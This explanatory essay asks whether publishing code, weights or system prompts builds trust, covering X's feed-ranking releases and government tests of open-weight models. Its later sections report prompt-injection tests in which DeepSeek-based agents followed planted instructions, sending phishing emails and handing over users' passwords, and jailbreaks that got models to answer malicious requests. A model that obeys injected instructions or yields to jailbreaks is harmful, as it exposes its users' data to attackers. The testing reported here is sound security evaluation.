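# Does publishing a system's code or weights produce public trust?

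## What companies publish and why it might build trust

Technology companies usually keep the workings of their products secret, but some have published parts of them, such as the code that orders a social media feed, the numerical weights of a language model, or the standing instructions that a chatbot receives. These companies hope to get free help from outside programmers. They also hope to gain trust, because they expect people to rely more readily on a system that anyone can inspect.

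Elon Musk has often claimed that publishing code builds trust. In May 2022, while he was trying to buy Twitter (now X), he wrote that open source was the way "to solve both trust and efficacy" (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Plan to open-source Twitter algorithm raises transparency, revenue questions*, 2022). The company published much of its feed-ranking code on 31 March 2023. That day, Musk told listeners to a live audio broadcast that the goal was "to build trust through transparency with users" and that nobody should trust a social media algorithm that is a black box (Gorrell, *Twitter Open Sourcing Its Algorithm, Explained*). In its announcement, Twitter said it wanted the trust of "our users, customers, and the general public".

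In July 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all of X's code and wrote that "trust through total transparency is the only thing that should be believed", as Social Media Today reported. Ten days later he repeated the promise and said that only full transparency earns trust, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball salaries and television. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and said it would publish them from then on, so that the public could comment on every change. The company expected this to build trust in Grok as a "truth-seeking" AI, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok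 system prompts*.

### What a company can publish

Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build a program. A competent reader can follow the order of operations and find any rule written by hand, such as a bonus for paying subscribers, but the code does not contain what the system has learned from data. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that programmers do not write down how to rank posts, because machine-learning models learn this from records of users' past behaviour. Someone who has only the code cannot find out why a particular post reached a particular person. They could train the models on made-up data, as Twitter suggested, but Narayanan thinks this would mostly help engineers who want to practise building such systems.

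Ranking coefficients are the multipliers that turn predicted reactions into a post's score. The feed's models estimate how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by its coefficient and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals go higher in the feed. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the formula Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. Suppose a pleasant photograph has a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while a provocative opinion has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Counting a retweet as one point, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.177 and the opinion scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32, so the opinion ranks higher even though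 it is a third as likely to be liked.

So a few numbers can give an outsider a fair idea of what an operator rewards. Narayanan considered the formula the most important thing Twitter disclosed, and pointed out that it was not in the code. Twitter stored the coefficients separately, and platforms adjust them often, so a published table soon goes out of date. Doubling a post's score also doesn't necessarily double its audience, because reach depends on how users respond, and their responses affect later rankings.

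Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. People cannot read them as instructions, but they can run them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can ask it questions, count its errors and train it further without the maker watching. Meta built Muse Glimmer, a family of models released in August 2026, to run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Releasing a social feed's ranking models is much harder because they have learned from users' private behaviour. In Narayanan's view, Twitter could not publish its ranking models without violating those users' privacy.

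A system prompt is a text that a company places ahead of every conversation with a chatbot. It is written in ordinary language, so a lay reader can follow it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* compares it to operating instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, recorded that in July 2025 xAI added a line requiring that Grok's answers come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Readers can learn from this line what xAI asked for, but not whether Grok complies or what it picked up in training. Anthropic published the prompts of its Claude models, with a promise to keep them current, nine months before xAI published Grok's, although Neowin credited xAI with being the first leading AI company to publish such prompts. Willison (2024) found that Claude's prompts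 read a little like documentation that Anthropic had never thought to write.

Training data is the material a model learned from, such as web pages and books for a language model, or records of likes and replies for a feed. Researchers who have the data can search it for what the model might have learned, and if they also have the training code, they can try to rebuild the model. Narayanan considers data much more important than code, because two models that learn from the same data with different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two that learn from different data with the same algorithm. Patrick Hall, a professor of data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point to S&P Global Market Intelligence in 2022, before Twitter released anything. He said it is very hard to understand a machine-learning algorithm without its data.

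### Whose trust, and in what

Musk talks about trust as something a company should have more of. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this is the wrong aim. In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, she gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings. The proper aim, she said, is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Deciding whether to give someone trust means judging their trustworthiness, which depends on whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Asked "Do you trust schoolteachers?", a sensible person will reply "To do what?" O'Neill would trust one teacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

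By this standard, releasing a bad system's code would do harm if it led people to trust the system, and would succeed if it led them to stop using it.

O'Neill (2002) doubted that openness does much for trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that transparency destroys secrecy, but that the real threat to trust is deception, which can continue in the open. She added that large amounts of unsorted information confuse people, and that if somebody sorts it for them, they have to trust that person. She also observed that trust seemed to have declined as transparency increased. This is her weakest point, because the same lectures question the polls behind the supposed decline. People who tell a pollster that they mistrust an institution often keep relying on it when they could do otherwise. She is more persuasive when she explains that people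 place trust well by tracing specific claims to particular sources and running some checks.

Her doubts about polls apply to technology too. She argued that where people have no real alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust. Somebody who stays on X because their customers are there may not trust it at all.

Few people can run O'Neill's checks on published code. Hall expected source code and system diagrams to be accessible to "a very small number of experts", and he contrasted an algorithm's technical specification with an account of "how it impacts you as a consumer". Experts can examine the files and form a view, but most people will at best read a headline about what an expert found, so their trust depends on the expert and the newspaper as much as on the company. The law may also let regulators demand material that no company would put online. Narayanan had some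 hope for the auditing requirements of the European Union's Digital Services Act.

People can trust a product without trusting its maker. Musk was talking about the feed when he said in 2023 that users should be able to trust that nobody had manipulated what they see. He also wrote "most importantly, we hope to earn your trust", meaning trust in the company, in a post that TheBlaze's *Twitter to release code on tweet recommendations, Musk says* reproduces. A person might let a Meta model summarise their medical letters offline on their own laptop, but still refuse to send Meta the letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have written mostly about trust between persons, with some work on groups and institutions. It is not obvious that good evidence about a piece of software should also count as evidence about the firm behind it, which can change the software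 tomorrow.

### Three routes from publication to trust

Publication could produce trust by inspection, by signal or by control, and companies tend to run these together.

Inspection means that someone outside the company checks the system and the public hears the result. Twitter hoped in 2023 that the "collective intelligence and expertise of the global community" would turn up problems, and Musk predicted that the company would find the process embarrassing at first and then fix the mistakes quickly. He also presented the release of the code as a way to test suspicions. As Fortune (2023) described his reasoning, if users believed that Twitter was "shadow banning" people, or reducing their reach without telling them, the code would finally expose it. Fixing a fault makes a system more trustworthy even if nobody outside the company hears about it. Testing a suspicion also gives the public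 evidence, which would be worth little if it could never be bad for the company.

Publishing can work as a signal even if nobody reads what was published, because people take the company's willingness to publish as a good sign. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back her socks without asking questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. Fortune noted that many internet companies guard their algorithms almost like state secrets, so a company that gives one away appears to be taking a risk, and an onlooker may reason that a company with something to hide would not take it. How good that reasoning is depends on how much the company has exposed. The sock shop loses money on every refund, but a company that picks which files to release can leave out the ones that would hurt it.

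Publishing a system might also build trust by giving users control, since people who run it themselves need its maker less. This is the main idea of *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that accompanied the release of Muse Glimmer. Nolan (2026) covered the release in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Zuckerberg argues that AI is safest when many people hold it, rather than a single company or government. He also expects people to turn down agents, which are AIs that act on a user's behalf, unless they feel safe giving them private information and sensitive tasks. Someone who runs a model on their own machine does not have to worry that the maker will read their conversations or suddenly change the model's behaviour.

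Control reduces the trust a person needs but may not increase the trust they have. Users still need some trust, because they depend on whatever training put into the model's weights, which nobody can read. Control also suits some products far better than others. A language model can fit on a laptop, but nobody can run X at home, because a social network consists largely of other people's posts. Zuckerberg's essay also promises a private mode for Meta's agents in which even Meta could not see a user's information. If the agent runs on Meta's computers, this mode gives the user less control than it seems to, because they must either believe the promise or have somebody inspect the system.

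### What inspection requires

Musk's argument relies mostly on inspection, the longest route to trust. Five things have to happen before published code can give an ordinary person a sound reason to change their mind.

1. The company releases enough to answer the question. Somebody who wants to know whether a feed favours one political party needs more than code if the models learned the ranking from data. When Musk announced a new release in January 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, hoped that it would be "verifiable and replicable" and proposed that outsiders audit anonymised likes and posts after a delay, as BeInCrypto reported.
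2. The published version is the one in use. Mismatches are a common complaint about corporate releases, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. Musk's July 2026 promise included outside reviewers who would confirm the match, although IT之家 noted at the time that X had not named them or explained how they would work.
3. Competent people read it. Putting files online invites such readers but does not supply them, and the work takes time that somebody has to pay for.
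4. Those readers reach findings that other people can understand. This can defeat insiders, too: Musk himself wrote in 2023 that Twitter's algorithm was "not fully understood internally".
5. The public hears the findings and believes the people who report them.

A failure at any one of these steps stops the process. A flawless audit is no evidence about the feed people see if it examined the wrong version, and a correct finding won't change public opinion if nobody reports it. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Publication can still do some good when a late step fails. A volunteer who finds a security hole and gets the company to close it has made the product safer, even if the public never learns of it.

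## What X has published about its feed ranking

How much someone can learn from X's code about whether X is hiding their posts depends on which release they read. Twitter published its ranking coefficients in 2023 but none of its trained models. In January 2026 X published a new system without the coefficients, and in August it added them and most of its filters. Musk promised in July 2026 that, once X finished a security review, it would publish the whole codebase and have outsiders check it against the live system, according to TechNews 科技新報's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

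### How X builds a feed

The notes that X (2026) published with its code describe how the program fills the "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

The program first gathers candidate posts using two components. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. The program then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user blocked or muted, and posts that contain a muted word.

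Phoenix next predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. It uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. The transformer takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares, and gives a probability for each of fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it and lingering over it, as well as blocking its author and reporting it. X designed the transformer so that its predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts are in the same batch.

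The program turns the probabilities into a single number:

score = sum over all actions of (ranking coefficient × predicted probability)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive coefficients, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post likely to annoy the user loses points. The program then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that no single account fills the feed, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Finally, it sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and checks them for deleted posts, spam and gore.

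### March 2023: coefficients without the models

Twitter's 2023 system had the same overall structure but used older components. About half of its candidate posts came from accounts the user followed, according to the description X keeps with the 2023 code. A neural network called the heavy ranker predicted how the user would react to posts.

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes Twitter's announcement that it would not release training data or model weights "at this point". Social Media Today reported that the company also withheld code it thought would endanger users or help people manipulate the platform. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that Twitter had left out the code for training the models that detect most kinds of rule-breaking. He called this a significant omission because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts silently instead of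 deleting them. Musk had offered the code as a way to expose shadow banning, but the release lacked much of the system that could carry it out.

Sol Messing reached a similar view in an analysis republished by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. He saw no sign that the published files were fake, but he called the release "highly redacted". Much of the code that gathers posts from strangers was missing, along with its models. He thought even a complete release would leave a lot unexplained, because the code, models and data combine into a system that behaves differently for every user. Researchers would have to test its behaviour, and Twitter had just raised the price of the data they needed to $500,000 a year.

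Messing did learn from the files that Twitter's engineers had been collecting statistics on how Musk's own posts fared, and on lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. He thought the party lists were there to check that new features affected both sides equally. Twitter deleted this code from the public repository almost immediately, but copies of the earlier version survived.

Reports disagree about the 2023 coefficients. Citing an explanatory file, Messing wrote within days of the release that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) repeats both ratios. The values usually cited from the 2023 repository are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author engages with. By these values, a reply is worth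 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the values for likes and both kinds of reply, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives those for likes and retweets.

Engadget's figure of 75 is correct, but its 27 is either out of date or confuses likes with retweets. It is probably out of date, since Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter had already changed the file once. Landian News also reports that the values were replaced, and says Twitter called the old ones a leftover from co-founder Jack Dorsey's time. But in the old values Landian News describes, a like outweighed a retweet, which doesn't fit Messing's reading either. Those values may have come from elsewhere in the code, since Messing warned that people were mistaking settings from Twitter's search engine for the feed's.

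With the correction, the formula appears to favour argument less strongly. In the earlier comparison of a pleasant photograph with a provocative opinion, the opinion scored 0.32 and the photograph 0.177. With 13.5 points for a reply instead of 27, the opinion still ranks higher, but only narrowly, at 0.185 to 0.164.

The 2023 code also revealed a multiplier for posts by Twitter Blue subscribers. Messing read it as doubling a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadrupling it among those who did. Narayanan called it completely incorrect to take this as two to four times the audience. A score only determines the order of posts. Suppose a user reads thirty posts before closing the app, and the thirtieth has a score of 0.5. If the multiplier raises a subscriber's post from 0.1 to 0.4, the user still won't see it. If it raises the post from 0.2 to 0.8, the user will see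 it, and their response will affect later rankings. Narayanan concluded that only Twitter could know how much the multiplier increased subscribers' reach, and only if it had run an experiment that applied the multiplier in some users' feeds but not in others.

He was more positive about the formula itself. No major platform had published one before, and he was pleased that Twitter's didn't seem to count lingering on a post, because counting it tends to reward posts that people can't help staring at. However, X's 2026 system does predict whether users will linger.

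Twitter changed the coefficient file soon after it released the code in 2023, and somebody later edited the repository's front page to use the name X. Neither edit would have kept the ranking code consistent with the live feed. Social Media Today slightly overstates the case when it says that, despite Musk's promises, the company never updated the code.

### January and May 2026: a new system with the numbers removed

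On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm in seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The EU had fined X €120 million in December for transparency failures, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* suggests that X released the code partly to placate European regulators.

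The new system relied much more on what a neural network had learned. According to heise online, the 2023 system used hundreds of inputs that engineers had chosen by hand, such as whether a post contained images or how many followers its author had. X said that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and relied on the transformer to determine relevance from each user's history. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the old system calculated scores from actual like and share counts, while the new one uses Grok's guesses. That exaggerates the difference, since the 2023 formula also used predicted probabilities and the change was in how the system produces them.

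Engineers at X still decide how much each user action counts toward a post's ranking. The May code adds up 22 actions using weights that they tune by hand, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. But X removed the weights' values in January "for security reasons". Readers of the code could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted for it, but not by how much, so X was disclosing less about the weights than Twitter had in 2023.

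X also withheld the trained model and the data. *x-algorithm/phoenix* (2026), a copy of the folder from that day, lists Python programs for defining and running Phoenix, and heise online confirms that the model's internal parameters were not public.

The researchers Engadget interviewed in February were unimpressed by what X had published. Lazzaroni, who builds simulated social networks to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce X's ranking. "We don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm," he said. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the rest of the code.

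John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that the release gave "a pretense" of transparency by suggesting that outsiders could use it for oversight. He also doubted the advice users were drawing from the code, such as posting more video or sticking to one subject. "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released," he said. He thought the new design had made X harder for its own engineers to understand, because more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks.

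*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also doubts that publishing part of the code can bring clarity, because outsiders know so little about Grok's role. The January files contained nothing that could settle whether X systematically favours some political content, the question heise online considered unanswered.

X's next update notes are dated 15 May, more than sixteen weeks after the January release. Outsiders could now run the system from end to end. X supplied a single program that retrieves and then ranks posts, along with a small trained version of Phoenix that has two transformer layers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. It also added the code that places advertisements and a service called Grox, which sorts posts by subject and looks for spam and rule-breaking. It would be risky to infer from the small version's scores how the full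 model treats a particular user or opinion.

### August 2026: production coefficients and filters

On 13 August, X published a new codebase that it described as 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code, and hoped to build a system that they like, trust and find fair.

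X again published the coefficients. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or quotation, and 20 for copying a post's link, forty times as much as a like. The negative values were larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for marking a post "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

Readers quickly calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's engineers added an explanation the next day. The program multiplies each coefficient by the probability that this particular viewer will act, not by the number of people who already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large coefficient it would have no effect on the score. If a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 and the report subtracts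 0.0234. X also said that a negative reaction affects ranking only when the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link to a post and reports it together should therefore have little effect on its reach.

The release also showed how X adjusts scores and reorders posts after computing the sum. X halves the score for each further post by the same author, but never to below a quarter of its original value. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. Another component then rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. A separate rule moves new posts by small accounts up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

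The filter code was most useful to people who suspect X of hiding their posts. X labels posts and accounts for spam, malicious links, abuse and many other things. Some labels keep a post out of strangers' recommendations but leave it visible to the author's followers. Antipov points out that this fits a common complaint from authors, that their regular audience keeps responding but new viewers suddenly stop arriving. The code can show that X has such a mechanism, but not whom it has affected. To fill that gap, X began testing a tool that shows users the labels on their own accounts and posts.

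### Which objections X answered

The August release fully resolved the complaint about missing coefficients. It also supplied much of what Narayanan had found missing from the published safety systems in 2023. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, reports that X still withheld the instructions it gives to Grox and some rule files, and replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. Readers could therefore see what a label does to a post, but not always why a post receives it.

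X published synthetic data instead of the training data that Foroughifar wanted. Programmers can use the synthetic data to check that the training code runs, but not to find a bias in the records used to train the real model.

X released the code that trains and runs Phoenix, which was part of what Lazzaroni had asked for, but accounts differ on whether it also released the trained model. Antipov writes that X published a full version of Phoenix, whereas earlier releases had contained mostly a demonstration. *What's missing* says that X published Phoenix's architecture without "its trained numbers", and lists the live model weights among the things X withheld.

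The two accounts are compatible if Antipov means the programs, and the details he gives suggest that he does. He lists model code, training code and server code, along with synthetic data and reduced configurations that let outsiders experiment without X's infrastructure. He doesn't mention a file of trained production weights. Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "weights", which programmers use for both the coefficients in the formula and the numbers inside the network. The production weights X released in August were the coefficients. The only trained ranking model it is known to have published is May's miniature, so it appears never to have released the production model. *What's missing* is the only one of these accounts to say so outright, and it has no named author.

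If X released the full model, it would face the privacy problem that Narayanan raised in 2023, because Phoenix was trained on users' activity on the platform. X could answer some questions without releasing it, for example by letting researchers submit invented posts and user histories and see the predictions.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

X kept updating the code through the autumn. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the X user ThePeterMick, describes an early December update of 211 files. ThePeterMick reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. By then a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. Only the order of the scores matters, so it helps to also express each coefficient as a multiple of the coefficient for a like. The August values below are Antipov's, and the December values come from the thread.

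| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86.4 | −78.7 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 | −62.4 | −44.1 |
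| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 | −117.6 | −83.1 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 | −468 | −330.5 |

The thread presents the change to "not interested" as a harsher penalty, which is true compared with the week before, when the penalty equaled 75 likes. But since August the weight of a like has grown faster than the penalties, so every penalty in the table is now milder when measured in likes. The "not interested" weight went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September and to −52.272 in mid-October. Each step increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which suggests that somebody is adjusting it by hand.

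Even with the coefficients public, a reader can't always tell which rules are active. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, it doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks those posts. But *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* points out that the final setting that turns this rule on or off is missing from the public code. ThePeterMick thinks the rule is probably on, because X would be unlikely to look up the labels of 200 posts each time it builds a feed and then ignore them. That is a reasonable guess, but an author whose post has such a label still can't be sure how it affects the post's ranking.

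The harder limit is in the predictions. Take the December coefficients for a like and for "not interested", and ignore every other action. Suppose that Phoenix gives a post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested":

0.10 × 0.708 − 0.001 × 55.72 = 0.0708 − 0.0557 ≈ +0.015

Now suppose that the chance of "not interested" is 0.2%:

0.10 × 0.708 − 0.002 × 55.72 = 0.0708 − 0.1114 ≈ −0.041

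The score changes sign at a probability of about 0.13%. A real post's score has many more terms, but the example shows how much can depend on a tiny difference in one prediction. Somebody who knows the formula can tell that the second post did worse because Phoenix predicted that more people would dismiss it, but not whether that prediction was due to the post's subject, its author's history, its language or its politics. This is Thickstun's objection, and publishing the coefficients doesn't answer it. To find out, an outsider would need access to the production model, so that they could change one thing about the post at a time and see how the prediction changes.

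## What open language models let outsiders check

Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can run experiments that X's feed doesn't allow, changing one thing at a time, as often as they like. They still can't determine what its maker intended by inspecting the model.

### What the download contains

The download page for *GLM-5.3*, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, offers the model's weights in the Safetensors file format, along with Z.ai's own licence and a few lines of code that load the model.

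Most of the download is tables of numbers. Each table is labeled with its place in the network, such as the twelfth layer. A few small text files give the number of layers and list the word fragments the model can read and write. To produce a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through one table after another, and calculates a probability for each fragment that could come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again.

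The numbers in a model's file have no labels, because nobody decided what each one is for. During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to all of them to improve the model's predictions. What the model learns about Taiwan is spread over a great many numbers, each of which also helps with other subjects. A reader of X's code can find the rule that removes posts containing muted words, but if a model refuses to discuss Taiwan, no line in its file states that rule. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited it. Reading them at one per second would take about 89,000 years and would not reveal how the model behaves.

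### Testing a copy

Outsiders learn about an open model mostly by running it, and they don't need the maker's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September 2026. Anthropic, which sells competing models, published its own on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding, but anybody with enough computing power can repeat the test on the same file. Japan's AI safety institute published an assessment on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

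Testers can do less without a model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out in July, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, the British and American institutes ran only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models.

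A downloaded model stays the same, while a company can change a hosted model between tests. A second team can therefore check the first team's result on the same model, and it is clear which version a score belongs to. Companies sometimes advertise a score from a different version than the one they release, as Meta did with Llama 4's leaderboard score.

The same file can still give different results if people run it differently. Anzen Research found that K3's rates of misaligned and persuasive behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations, and warned that some of its refusal figures measured the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. CAISI controlled the set-up more closely for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had configured the model correctly.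 It also warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results.

Running a downloaded copy privately also helps testers, because a company that never sees the test questions can't train its next model on them. Several governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices partly because it sends data to China, which a downloaded copy doesn't need to do. But most people can't run the largest models on their own computers. At one byte per number, K3 would need about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, nearly ninety times as much as a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most people who want to use it will have to rent it from a hosting company, which can see what they type.

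### What government testers found

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies.

The largest differences were in security. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and inserted malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or handed over the user's passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests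 and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek was closer on performance, though the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

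CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". A sceptical reader has good reason to want the results checked. Because DeepSeek published the weights, others can check them, at least for the public benchmarks.

CAISI's later reports have been less one-sided. In July 2026 it tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on agents built on GLM-5.2, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. So DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 don't show that Chinese open-weight models are inevitably insecure. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI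 added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway. Outsiders can therefore use the same access to examine a model or to make it more dangerous.

Outside tests can also correct a maker's account of its own model. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, performed about as well as American models two months older. CAISI (2026) found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, including two whose questions were not public.

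| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. DeepSeek's numbers weren't false, but it had chosen tests on which its model did well. V4 Pro might have seen some of the public questions in training, but the table doesn't prove it, because the private tests are also harder and so leave more room for models to differ.

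Tests by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, give some independent support. It measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had matched it with in its own hacking tests.

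These government reports include American open-weight models mainly for comparison. In December 2025, CAISI listed gpt-oss beside Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored higher than gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks.

### Censorship inside the weights

A chatbot may refuse a political question because of its training, or because the company runs a separate filter over its replies. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell which when the weights are closed. If the weights are public, outsiders can run the model without the company's filter and see how much censorship remains.

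A lot of censorship remains in DeepSeek-R1. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. Most came from Reddit and Twitter, and a language model wrote some. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, since refusing it might just be ordinary caution. This step was necessary because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the questions in an existing collection on Chinese politics. That left about 10,030 questions that R1 censored and the American models didn't.

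R1 explicitly refused to answer only 2.7% of these questions. It answered the rest with a stock statement favourable to China and skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first. The split depends on how the team gathered its questions, but a study that counted only refusals could miss most of the censorship.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) also measured accuracy. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question a hundred times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

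The language of the question matters too. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so someone testing it only in English could easily have thought it nearly uncensored.

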